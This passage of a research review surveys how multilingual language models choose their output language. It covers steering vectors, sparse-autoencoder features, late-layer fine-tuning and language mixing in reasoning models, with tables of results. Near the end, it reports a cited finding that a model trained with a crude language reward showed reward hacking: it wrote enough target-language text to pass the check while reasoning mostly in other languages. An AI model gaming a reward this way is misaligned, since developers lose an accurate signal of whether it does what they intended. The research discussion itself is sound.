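The simplest vector did best on Llama, even though the researchers built it from ordinary web text instead of translations. They used 10 million tokens per language, which is probably enough for the topics to balance out fairly well. On Aya, which usually answers in the requested language, asking for the language worked better than any kind of steering.

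The probe directions did poorly although probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 of Llama onwards. The best direction for telling two languages apart is evidently not the best one for changing the output. Principal components did poorly because *CLaS-Bench* calculates them within each language after subtracting that language's average. This removes most of what distinguishes the language from others, so the remaining components should mainly reflect content. Goncharov's team avoided this problem by comparing translations with one another.

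Llama scored poorly with prompting partly because it rarely answered in English when the prompt told it to. Only 3.7% of its answers were in English. Since 3.1% of the questions were already in English, Llama must have failed to do so almost every time the question was in another language. Steering raised the share of English answers to 96.3%.

#### Which layers work best

In Llama, weak steering was enough to change the output language in the early layers, while later layers needed stronger steering. Strong steering made the text incoherent when applied in the early layers, but the answers stayed relevant when it was applied in later ones. Layer 20 of 32 worked best. The researchers link this to the vectors for different languages being least alike in layers 22 to 32.

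But in Aya, where languages also differ most in the later layers, steering worked best at layer 4. Sterz and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 at every layer except one, varying which layer they left out. Leaving out layer 1 or 2 reduced LPR the most, and layers 22 to 27 also mattered more than the middle ones. So we can't tell where the model normally selects a language from the layer where steering works best, because a vector added early stays in the residual stream and can influence every later layer.

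#### Languages that steering could hardly reach

The averages hide several failures in Llama:

| Target language | Vector, right language | Vector, relevance | English request, right language | English request, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 51.7% | 48.0% | 95.8% | 74.5% |
| Georgian | 21.3% | 71.9% | 91.9% | 71.2% |
| Maltese | 8.7% | 72.9% | 94.8% | 53.8% |
| Tibetan | 4.5% | 79.1% | 64.6% | 22.6% |

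The vector's relevance scores are misleading here because the judge scores answers without regard to their language. Most of the answers steered toward Maltese weren't in Maltese.

Weak competence in the language explains part of the problem, especially in Tibetan, where answers were mostly useless even when the prompt explicitly requested the language. It doesn't explain why Llama wrote Georgian 91.9% of the time when asked but only 21.3% of the time under steering. An explicit request must trigger Georgian through some mechanism that the vector doesn't reproduce. The researchers used the same layer and strength for every language, so choosing them separately for each language might have helped.

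### Steering with a single feature

A difference of averages may contain many things besides language, while sparse-autoencoder features are meant to be more selective. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for features in two Gemma 2 models whose activation differed most between 1,000 English sentences and their translations. They then increased the activation of one feature at one layer while the model continued 500 English prompts.

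In the larger, 42-layer model, steering with the best single feature for each language put 97.8% of continuations into Chinese, 93.8% into Japanese, 88.8% into Spanish and 85.2% into French. Steering at early layers had little effect. For Spanish and French, steering at layers 29 to 36 best combined the right language with similar content.

The researchers also traced where the features came from. At layer 29, one attention head contributed much more to each language's feature than any other head when the text was in that language. At layers 30 to 33, the signal came mostly from what layer 29 had already written into the residual stream. This fits the earlier point that attention must help carry information about language. But they measured only how closely each head's output aligned with the feature, and didn't remove the head to see whether the output language changed.

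#### Finding features without translations

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) identified language features using only text in the target language. It collected the features active in nearly all of about 100 sentences, then discarded any also active on random token sequences. Random tokens still activate features for punctuation and general text structure, but should rarely activate a feature for Polish. In Llama 3.1 8B, usually fewer than five features per language remained at a given layer. Removing a language's top two features raised the model's loss on text in that language and had little effect on its loss in other languages, as in Deng's earlier experiments.

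English was the exception. It had fewer specific features, its top one was hardly active, and removing its features changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is mixed with general concepts in these models. The method may also be responsible, because a random sample from the vocabulary contains many pieces of English words, so the filter could discard a real English feature along with the punctuation.

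The researchers used the features to steer three base models on translation. The prompt asked for a translation from English without naming the target language. They multiplied the share of outputs in the right language by the translation score, BLEU, and averaged the result over 12 languages and three datasets:

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the language in the prompt | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |
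| Difference of averages | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| LangFIR features | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |

LangFIR did slightly better than the simpler difference-of-averages vector but was less reliable for some languages. In Llama, LangFIR scored 2.7 for Dutch and 4.5 for Vietnamese, while the difference-of-averages vector scored 23.7 and 19.7.

### Steering or simply asking?

Prompting for the target language worked clearly better than steering in this translation test, but worse when the models had to answer questions about an English passage. Wong and colleagues scored those answers by their overlap with the correct answer in the target language. Prompting averaged 10.8, compared with 18.9 for the difference of averages and 19.4 for LangFIR. The prompted models almost always answered in English.

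Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, a paper for a student workshop at the EACL conference. They steered with single features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In translation, steering put 92% of outputs into the right language on average, slightly less than prompting did, but the translation scores were much lower. For German, Llama scored 18.3 BLEU with steering and 37.6 with prompting.

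Zwirner and colleagues attribute the gap to what the steered models wrote after translating. The models produced mostly correct translations, then continued with invented sentences or strings of repeated digits. The sample outputs suggest that this is only part of the reason. In one, steering changed the words to German without fully changing the grammar. The translation begins with "Auf Montag", a literal rendering of "on Monday" where German uses "Am Montag", and then follows English word order.

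For question answering, they gave Llama 100 English passages and questions per target language and had GPT-4 judge the answers:

| Target language | Method | In target language | Correct, among all answers | Correct, among those in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Prompting | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| | Steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
| | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Prompting | 29% | 18% | 62% |
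| | Steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Prompting | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| | Steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Among answers in the right language, steering alone was 4 to 7 points less accurate than prompting. Some of these comparisons use few answers, with only 20 prompted answers in Chinese, so chance could explain the difference.

Both studies used base models, so they may understate how well prompting works in a chat model such as Aya.

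Prompting and steering together were the most effective way to change the output language. If the two methods succeeded independently, at least one should have produced German in 1 − 0.64 × 0.62 = 60% of cases, but the combination did so in 84%. The combination also did better than this calculation predicts in Spanish and Chinese. This would be expected if the request and the vector both add to the same language score, so that two small increases together are enough to overtake English.

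### How closely have researchers checked the meaning?

Most of these tests can detect gibberish or a change of subject, but not a change in what the answer says. In *CLaS-Bench*, the judge is given only the question and the final answer, and a coherent answer on the right topic gets full marks even if it gives different advice from the unsteered one.

Chou and colleagues measured meaning with LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors in any language. They compared each steered output with its English prompt, and the average similarity ranged from 0.40 for French to 0.51 for Chinese. They take these scores as a sign that steering preserves meaning, because two unsteered English continuations of the same prompt scored only 0.46. But two continuations can make different points, so a score at that level is evidence of little more than a shared subject.

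In one example, the prompt was "Artificial intelligence is important because". The unsteered model wrote that artificial intelligence can help solve problems. When steered towards Spanish, it wrote that artificial intelligence is the intelligence human beings have, and that no other animal can have it. The topic stayed the same, but the claim changed and no longer made sense.

A better test would use questions whose answers contain several specific facts, and check whether each fact is still correct after the language changes. It would also compare the differences between steered and unsteered answers with the ordinary differences between two unsteered answers to the same question. The question-answering results come closest to this, though their answers are short.

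Stronger steering makes the problem worse. Sterz and colleagues had to exclude settings that made the model repeat a word or phrase from the target language. Zwirner and colleagues raised their usual strength by half without lowering BLEU, but they expect a larger increase to harm the text.

### What a successful vector proves

Steering shows that these models contain a direction that can be used to change the output language. The same vector works on questions about stress, spacecraft and medieval knights, and mostly leaves the topic unchanged. No single vector could do this if French were represented differently for every concept. For widely spoken languages, the results are evidence against the view that knowledge of each language is thoroughly mixed with content.

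These results don't show that the model normally uses this direction to choose a language. Researchers calculate most of the vectors from text the model reads, so the vectors may represent the input language. ReCoVeR adds them to the prompt as well as to the answer, so it could work by making a German prompt look French to later layers, which then continue in French as they would after any French prompt. Lopo and colleagues define versions of their method that change only the prompt or only the generated tokens, and comparing the two is one way to test this. Wong and colleagues change only the latest position at each step, so disguising the whole prompt can't be the only way steering works.

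Successful steering also doesn't rule out other causes of confusion. Strong enough steering towards Thai would overcome a strong English default, or the output-vector bias that Zhang and colleagues describe, without correcting either.

To show that language confusion occurs because a model underuses this direction, researchers would need to measure the direction's signal for the user's language before and after English-only tuning. The signal should be weaker after tuning, and weakest when the model answers in the wrong language. Restoring it to its earlier level, and no further, should then bring back the right language. None of these studies ran these tests, and most of their models were either base models or models that rarely confused languages when expected to answer in the user's language.

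Gemma 2 2B is the closest to a relevant case, because this chat model often answers in English whatever the language of the question. The fixed vector didn't help on Hindi prompts, where LPR went from 67.0% to 66.0%, or on Chinese ones, where it went from 57.5% to 56.5%. When English prompts asked for answers in those languages, a vector four times as strong that also subtracted English raised LPR from 84.0% to 99.7% for Hindi and from 70.0% to 87.4% for Chinese. The difference suggests that Gemma's problem with Hindi questions is more a strong bias towards English, which a small push towards Hindi doesn't overcome, than a missing Hindi signal.

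## Is output-language control weak because it was trained too little?

Finally, the separate-control account claims that the mechanism for choosing a language is weakly trained. This can mean at least three things. The model may have been trained on too few examples where it had to choose a language. Its signal for the right language may be small. Or that signal may have its normal strength, but English tuning has created a stronger push towards English.

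As the toy model showed, a weak French signal and a strong English default can produce the same output. The first meaning is about the model's history, and too few examples could cause either one.

| Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | The model makes errors even before English tuning, and more practice at choosing a language removes them without adding new knowledge |
| Small signal | The signal for French is smaller in failing answers than in successful ones, and restoring its normal size is enough |
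| Overridden signal | English tuning leaves the signal for French unchanged but increases the push towards English, and undoing that increase is enough |

Pretraining gives a model extensive training in continuing a text in the same language, because most documents stay in one language. French documents, for example, train it to follow French with French. Ordinary text rarely contains conflicting cues, such as English instructions followed by a Spanish question, so a model can have very little training in choosing the output language when cues conflict.

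### A choice that training easily moves

In *CoCo-CoLa*, Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) measured how tuning changes which language a model answers in when the task stays the same. They trained three Llama models to answer factual questions from memory, using a dataset with the same questions in several languages. One copy of each model learned the task in English and others in French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish.

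The researchers then asked, for example, French questions of both the English-tuned and the French-tuned copy. They counted an answer as correct in either French or English, and separately calculated what share of the correct answers were in French. They used only questions whose answers differ between the two languages, because a name such as "Paris" would count as both. These are the averages over the six languages for Llama 3.1 8B:

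| Version | Correct in either language | Share of correct answers in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Tuned in English | 56.1% | 11.0% |
| Tuned in the question's language | 52.2% | 89.8% |

The two tuned versions answered about the same number of questions correctly, but in different languages. After English tuning, the model could evidently still interpret French questions and find the answers.

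The base model already gave nearly half of its correct answers in English, though it got so few right that this figure is uncertain. So its choice of language was unreliable before English tuning, which fits the first meaning, and English tuning made it much worse, which fits the third. Training on the same questions in another language moved the choice just as far the other way. These results support calling output-language control weak in the sense that it is easy to change.

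Rahmati and colleagues used one set of training settings, chosen for accuracy. They acknowledge that a lower learning rate might have produced less bias towards English, as Chirkova and Nikoulina had found.

### Retraining the last two layers

If the last layers select the language, training only those layers should fix language confusion. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B, an older multilingual model. The study varied which parts of the prompt were in English and measured accuracy separately from the share of responses mainly in the right language.

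Qwen had the most trouble responding in the right language when the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, even though the instructions told it to reason and answer in the question's language. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, but only 8.35% of its responses were in the right language. On Spanish questions, it answered 76.9% correctly but responded in Spanish only 1.3% of the time.

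An MMLU answer is a single letter, so the language score mostly reflects the reasoning the model writes before it. The same is true of XQuAD, a test where the model copies an answer from a passage. Only 1.6% of Qwen's responses were mainly in Spanish, yet it scored 65.4% for word overlap with the Spanish reference answers. It probably reasoned in English and often copied the answer in Spanish. Qwen therefore clearly failed to follow the language instruction, but the failure affected its reasoning more than its final answers.

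For training, the researchers used 2,500 MMLU questions on business subjects, a fifth of which they held back for validation. The questions were in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and each came with written reasoning in the same language. They trained one copy of Qwen in full, one only in its last two layers, and one in randomly chosen layers. They then tested all three on other MMLU subjects, on XQuAD and on MGSM, a set of mathematical word problems. The table shows Qwen's results with English instructions and questions in other languages:

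| Layers trained | MMLU, right language | MMLU, accuracy | MGSM, right language | MGSM, accuracy | XQuAD, right language | XQuAD, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% | 6.8% | 57.0% | 11.0% | 52.7% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% | 95.0% | 87.0% | 100% | 51.9% |
| Last two | 99.6% | 74.4% | 98.6% | 84.6% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random | 98.3% | 1.7% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 97.9% | 1.1% |

Training the last two layers, which hold about 5% of the model's weights, corrected the output language as well as full training did, with only slightly lower accuracy on MMLU and MGSM. The training data contained no English questions, yet this copy answered 99.6% of English mathematics problems in English. It must have learned to use the language of the question rather than just avoid English.

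The repair also took very little training. After a single pass through the data, training only the last layer raised the average share of responses in the right language from 24.5% to 99.7% (these averages include English questions). Marchisio and colleagues had shown that about 10% multilingual data can prevent confusion during tuning. Here, some 2,000 examples repaired a model that was already confused. Qwen can't have needed long training to develop a way to select Spanish. More likely, it already had one but had rarely been trained to use it when the instructions were in English.

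#### The examples taught the task as well

Training improved accuracy even when Qwen already answered in the right language. On English mathematics problems with English instructions, it always answered in English before training, but training its last two layers raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 95.6%. It may have learned the expected answer format, or learned to reason briefly enough to finish within the 512-token limit. Some of the accuracy gain in other languages probably has the same cause, so that gain doesn't show that reasoning in the right language helps.

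#### What the random layers show

The copy with randomly chosen layers lost nearly all its accuracy, scoring 1.7% on MMLU. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the copy rarely produced a usable answer. Tamo and colleagues conclude that the choice of layers is essential.

The paper's figures make this less certain. Training the last four layers for five passes over the data was almost as destructive, with 2.1% accuracy and 45.4% of responses in the right language. Training the same layers for three passes gave 67.5% accuracy and 100% of responses in the right language. Some of these training runs were evidently unstable, which could also explain the failure of the random layers.

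The random layers seem able to affect language, since training them put 98.3% of MMLU responses into the right language. But the same copy wrote English only 1.2% of the time on English mathematics problems, so it had learned to switch away from English without learning when to do so.

The main MMLU result for the last two layers comes from the best of 25 combinations of layers and passes, which the researchers chose using the same questions that produced the reported score. This may inflate the score slightly. The MGSM and XQuAD results don't have this problem.

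#### Where does the fault begin?

Before training, Tamo and colleagues used the logit lens to track the language of the words at each layer. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, English led until about layer 55, when the other languages began to rise. After training, the middle layers looked the same, and translations of the same question still had very similar vectors there. They take this as evidence that they had isolated the language control in the final layers.

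But the researchers had frozen the middle layers, which come before the trained ones. Given the same prompt, those layers must produce exactly the same vectors as before training, so the similarity between translations couldn't have changed. The check therefore doesn't show that the middle layers worked correctly to begin with. The two trained layers also come well after layer 55, where the researchers place the start of language-specific processing, so they may compensate for a fault that arises earlier.

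*Language Defaults Before Content* examines translation prompts on which Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer base model, did badly. The researchers replaced the vector at the end of each prompt, one layer at a time, with one from a prompt that the model translated well. In six comparisons, the successful prompt called for English and the failing one for another language. The replacement began to turn the output into English at about layers 15 and 16, and a vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. So the vector at that depth contained a general push towards English but not yet the content of the sentence.

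The content appeared at layer 17. In a four-option reading test, accuracy with a vector from the same question in a better-understood language rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a vector from a different question, accuracy was 26%, about chance. The choice of a particular non-English language appeared only at about layer 24.

If English tuning makes the middle layers favour English more strongly, retraining the last two layers could counteract this without changing the middle layers. This is a conjecture, because the experiment used base models and mostly translation. Rahmati and colleagues' results are consistent with it. When they retrained only some layers of an English-tuned model in another language, retraining the later layers gave the best results in their two smaller models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, retraining the later half again worked best for output language,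 but the choice of layers made less difference to accuracy in the target language. In the International Conference on Machine Learning paper, tuning a few language-related neurons reduced switching, so a small change can be enough, but the fault may not have begun in those neurons.

### When a well-trained control stops working

An earlier experiment, *mmT5* (Pfeiffer, Piccinno and colleagues, 2023), pretrained a variant of mT5 on 100 languages. Every layer had shared weights and a small module for each language. German text, for example, passed through the shared weights and only the German modules. The larger version had 580 million shared parameters and 14 million for each language.

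The researchers also trained a comparison model in the same way, but with added modules of the same size that all languages shared. They then trained both models to summarize in Arabic, Chinese, English and Japanese, keeping the modules fixed, and tested them in other languages. For the model with separate modules for each language, they switched to the modules of the language being tested.

The comparison model wrote only 7% of its summaries in the right language, and freezing parts of its decoder, the half of the model that writes the output, helped little. The model with separate modules reached 99% when the researchers froze some of the decoder's shared weights, but only 1% when they trained all of them. So neither separate modules nor freezing was enough on its own.

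The 1% result shows that even a well-trained, correctly set language control can have little effect if the rest of the model changes. The modules had been trained throughout pretraining, their weights hadn't changed since, and the researchers had selected the right ones. Pfeiffer and colleagues explain that the shared weights had drifted during tuning and no longer worked properly with the modules. If chat models develop a similar control, English tuning could disconnect it without weakening it. That would fit Qwen's quick recovery, since reconnecting a working control should take less training than building a new one.

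The modules did more than switch the output language, however. The model had no module for Tagalog. Of the modules it did have, the Javanese one worked best on a Tagalog task that required interpreting commands, and Javanese is the available language most closely related to Tagalog. A module that only switched the output to Javanese shouldn't help with Tagalog, so it must also have contained some knowledge of Javanese that carried over.

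### How strong are the language signals?

Testing for the second meaning of "weakly trained", a small signal, requires a measurement inside the model. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, looked for such signals in small models they trained from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and a second set had four layers and 69 million. The researchers also trained a 12-layer model without any English and examined Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

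#### What a cross-layer transcoder does

A sparse autoencoder breaks up the vector at one point in a model. A transcoder instead imitates a calculation, in this case the feed-forward part of each layer. It reads the vector *h* that enters that part and calculates how active each of its features is:

activation = max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is the pattern the feature responds to and *b* is a constant. Each active feature then adds a vector to the imitated output:

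contribution = activation × *d*

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature has a separate direction *d* for its own layer and for every later one. A feature that detects French in layer 2 can therefore contribute directly to the imitated output of layer 11, so researchers don't have to find a new copy of it in each layer between. Anthropic's researchers used this kind of tool to map how Claude finds the opposite of "small". Harrasse and colleagues stopped training their transcoders once these accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the outputs, so their maps leave out some of what the models do.

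#### Sharing rises and falls with depth

Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by entropy, much as Tang and colleagues did for neurons. A high score means the languages share the feature.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the end, whatever the mixture of languages. Many features in the earliest layers responded to a single token, which usually belongs to one language. The four-layer models didn't show this rise and fall, perhaps because they had too few layers for each to specialize. Llama 3.2 1B showed this pattern, except for a jump in its last layer that the researchers think may come from how they trained the transcoder.

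The model that had seen no English produced the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so a shared middle stage doesn't depend on English.

#### A few late features carry the language

Near the end of the models, the researchers found a few features for each language that were active on a large share of its tokens, often between 50% and 100%. These features were inactive mostly at the start of a text, where the language could still have been English, French or German. They got much of their input directly from the tokens and from features in early layers, so information about the language can reach the end of the model without passing through the shared concepts.

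The dominant language had fewer of these features than the other languages. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English works as a default that needs less explicit support. Anthropic's researchers found something similar in Claude.

The researchers tested the late features by setting those for one language to zero and adding those for another, using values taken from a translation of the prompt. The right word in the new language moved well up the model's ranking of possible next words. But they usually had to change other features too, or try different strengths, to make it the top choice. So the late features help select the language but don't seem to be the whole mechanism. The paper's conclusion that such changes "can reliably shift the model's output language" goes further than this result.

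#### Before and after fine-tuning

To see what training strengthens, Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Arabic, German or Chinese. They also continued training its transcoder on the changed model so they could match each feature with its earlier version. Feature directions changed most in the late layers. In the last layer, the features that changed most tended to raise the probability of words in the fine-tuning language. Their vectors had also become longer, which the researchers take as a sign of stronger activation.

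This is the most direct evidence that the original signals were small, but a longer vector doesn't necessarily mean a stronger signal. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by its direction, so an activation of 3 with a vector of length 2 has the same effect as an activation of 2 with a vector of length 3. To show that the signal grew, the researchers would need to compare the products on the same text.

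The analysed errors were also mostly wrong words, not words in the wrong language. For example, when prompted in Arabic for the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90% English tended to repeat "men". Its map for Arabic lacked a group of features linking men and women that appeared in its maps for most other languages. Strengthening those features and weakening the ones for copying produced the correct answer. In this case, the model's problem was finding the right word in Arabic, not producing Arabic.

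The amount of training text explains only part of the weakness. In the model trained on equal amounts of all five languages, English prompts still activated the relevant features more strongly. The researchers attribute part of this to how the model splits words into tokens. Arabic averaged 1.97 tokens per word and English 1.53, and 89% of the Arabic tokens had no meaning alone, compared with 58% of the English ones. The first few layers had to reassemble Arabic words before later layers could use them. More training in choosing the output language wouldn't remove that disadvantage.

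All these models are tiny by current standards. The largest, Llama 3.2 1B, has about a thirtieth as many parameters as the Qwen model that Tamo and colleagues repaired. Because of limited memory, the researchers trained its transcoder with fewer features. The researchers also didn't compare models before and after English-only instruction tuning, so they can't show whether this tuning weakens the late language features or strengthens English.

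### Better selection or better command of the language?

Fine-tuning in a language may improve how well the model writes and reasons in it, as well as how reliably the model selects it. Tamo and colleagues' results help to separate the two, because they tested both brief and longer training. Each cell shows the share of Qwen's MMLU responses in the right language, followed by its accuracy:

| Language of the question | Before training | Last layer, one pass | Last two layers, five passes |
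|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.9%, 80.8% | 99.0%, 77.9% | 99.0%, 88.5% |
| Japanese | 28.9%, 61.5% | 100%, 73.1% | 100%, 81.7% |
| Arabic | 1.0%, 49.0% | 100%, 66.4% | 99.0%, 67.3% |
| Hindi | 11.5%, 49.0% | 100%, 23.1% | 100%, 47.1% |

One training pass corrected the model's choice of output language in all four languages. After that pass, the model could also reason in Spanish, Japanese and Arabic. In Hindi, its accuracy fell to about chance and recovered only with more training. The model evidently learned to select Hindi much faster than it learned to reason well in it.

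Part of the drop in Hindi could come from the 512-token limit, because Hindi text often takes more tokens than English. Each percentage also seems to be based on only about 100 questions. But there was a similar drop on XQuAD, where training the last two layers raised the share of responses in Hindi from 1.3% to 100% while the overlap with the correct answers fell from 46.2% to 30.9%. BLOOM is a more extreme case. Training its last layer raised the share of MMLU responses in the right language from 29.5% to 98.7%, but its accuracy stayed below chance.

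Weak command of a language can also cause errors after a model has found the right concept. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, asked Aya 23 8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. When the final word was wrong, they used the logit lens to check whether a correct translation into any language had appeared in an earlier layer. A correct translation had appeared in more than half of the failures for 65% of language pairs in Aya and 78% in Llama.

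The models usually turned these concepts into correct French or Indonesian. In Marathi, words from other languages disappeared in the last layers, but the models often failed to produce the correct Marathi word. The method probably overstates how often this happens, because it counts a correct word in any of many languages at any earlier layer, while the final answer has only one chance to be correct. Still, this bias alone doesn't easily explain the difference between Marathi and French.

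Tamo and colleagues retrain late layers to improve language selection, but these layers also seem to hold some of the model's ability to use the language. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model whose layers each contain many small feed-forward networks called experts. In each layer, a router picks a few experts to process each token. The researchers identified experts that the router used mainly for one language and blocked them in the early, middle or late layers.

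Blocking the late experts for Chinese made the model mix languages in its answer, as expected if they help select the language. But blocking a language's late experts also reduced accuracy on MGSM, from 84.8% to 72.4% in Bengali and from 54.8% to 20.4% in Swahili. In German, accuracy rose slightly, from 88.8% to 90.4%. MGSM answers are numbers, so switching to English shouldn't by itself make them wrong. The late experts for Bengali and Swahili must therefore do more than select the language, and retraining late layers could improve both language selection and the model's command of the language.

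## Is switching language always a failure of control?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers to problems whose answers can be checked. Some of these models switch between languages in their written steps, which researchers call language mixing. For example, a model given a mathematics problem in Chinese may reason in Chinese with some English phrases, then answer in Chinese. For a user who reads only the answer, this mixing is not a failure, and it might even help the model reason. If it does help, that would be a problem for the separate-control account, which holds that a model can change its output language without changing the content.

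### How rewarding right answers can spread mixing

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports mixing of English and Chinese in R1-Zero, a model trained only with rewards for right answers and a fixed format. For each question, the training procedure draws 16 answers from the model and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

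It then makes the text of above-average answers more probable, including the languages they are written in. If answers that mix languages are right slightly more often, mixing becomes more common, whether or not it made those answers right.

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried to find which training stage causes language mixing. They tested models from two families on the Chinese version of MATH500, a set of 500 math problems at high-school and early university level.

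| Model | Main training after pretraining | Problems with a language switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instructions and human preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning on right answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning on right answers | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instructions and human preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on right answers | 10.9% |
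| DeepSeek-R1 | The same, plus a reward for using one language | 27.1% |

Mixing was rare on the English version, where even QwQ-32B-Preview switched in only 0.6% of problems. R1-Zero mixed less than R1, the opposite of what DeepSeek reported. This may be because Li and colleagues always took the most probable token. Li and colleagues call their conclusion about reinforcement learning preliminary because the models differ in more than one stage of training.

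They also followed one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, through this training. The share of its answers that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100% over 1,800 steps. Mixed answers started with a higher average score than single-language ones (0.438 compared with 0.281), which would make mixing spread. The researchers write that mixed answers consistently did better, but at step 1,200 they scored lower (0.555 compared with 0.611). The percentages suggest 64 answers per checkpoint, so this exception may rest on only nine single-language answers.

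### More mixing on harder problems

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, measured mixing by identifying the language of each line and calculating the entropy of the languages' shares, which is 0 when every line is in the same language. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, entropy averaged 0.11 for elementary mathematics, 0.32 for high-school mathematics and 0.39 for college mathematics. Language detectors work badly on formulas, so part of this increase may be measurement error. But entropy also mostly rose with difficulty in logic puzzles, which contain little notation and require the model to work out which of two to eight characters always lie.

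Final answers stayed mostly in the language of the question even when the reasoning didn't. A model that reasons in a mix of Hindi and English but answers in Hindi can evidently still select Hindi. Wang and colleagues think this happens because training rewards or demonstrates good final answers but doesn't constrain the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues looked for internal causes of language mixing by applying the logit lens to the Llama model while it worked on Hindi puzzles. Latin-script tokens ranked first through most of the layers, and Hindi's Devanagari script appeared only in the last ones. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose both in the layers and in the written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.89. They conclude that mixing reflects the model's internal preferences.

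The correlation is based on only seven levels of difficulty, and the causation could be reversed, because once a model has written some English, its next tokens are more likely to be English. Taking the same measurement at the first word of the reasoning would avoid the second problem.

### What it costs to enforce one language

To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues removed English words from QwQ-32B-Preview's candidates for the next token while it worked on Chinese problems. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points from 90.6% (p = 0.0017), a big effect given that only about 4% of the tokens had been in English. But on 118 fill-in problems from China's college entrance exam, the same restriction raised accuracy.

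Blocking English tokens forces the model to continue with a less probable Chinese token wherever an English one would have come next, and all the later steps build on that token. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this disturbance could itself lower accuracy.

#### A reward for consistency

Training a model to keep to one language should disturb it less. DeepSeek did this for R1 with an extra reward:

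language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

Reasoning with 180 Chinese words out of 200 would earn a language-consistency reward of 0.9 if Chinese is the target. The developers added this reward to the others. Even small differences in it can matter, because when all 16 answers to a question are right, their correctness rewards don't distinguish them, and the most consistent answers get the positive advantages.

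The company's researchers tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Consistency fell steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, performance was comparable in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. Li and colleagues, among others, cite this result as a sign that mixing languages helps reasoning, but they studied mathematics, where *DeepSeek-R1* reports almost no loss in performance.

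A cruder reward can increase language mixing. M-Thinker, another training method, checks only whether the reasoning as a whole is in the right language. In tests reported in *AdaMame* (2026), the share of a model's reasoning texts that contained more than one language rose from 56.7% before M-Thinker training to 82.0% after it. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) attributes such results to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what its designers wanted. Here the model wrote enough of the target language to pass the language check but did much of the reasoning in English and Chinese.

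A reward also can't strengthen behaviour that almost never occurs. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 reasoning texts contained any Japanese, all for tasks that asked for it. A version further pretrained on Japanese text reached 100% within a few hundred steps, even on English questions. Its accuracy was competitive on most English benchmarks but lower on several Japanese ones, perhaps because most of the training problems were in English. Tuning models to reason in Greek had likewise left accuracy almost unchanged in the best case.

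#### Starting the reasoning in the right language

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a gentler method than blocking tokens. They wrote the first sentence of the reasoning in the language of the question and let the model continue freely. The table compares this with asking the model to think in that language. Each cell gives the share of the reasoning in the question's language, then accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

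| Model | Language | Asked | First sentence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | English | 96%, 77% | 96%, 71% |
| Qwen3-14B | French | 1%, 72% | 94%, 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | Swahili | 2%, 48% | 96%, 24% |
| DeepSeek's 70B Llama | English | 95%, 84% | 95%, 86% |
| DeepSeek's 70B Llama | Hindi | 4%, 65% | 73%, 75% |
| DeepSeek's 70B Llama | Bengali | 1%, 51% | 91%, 62% |

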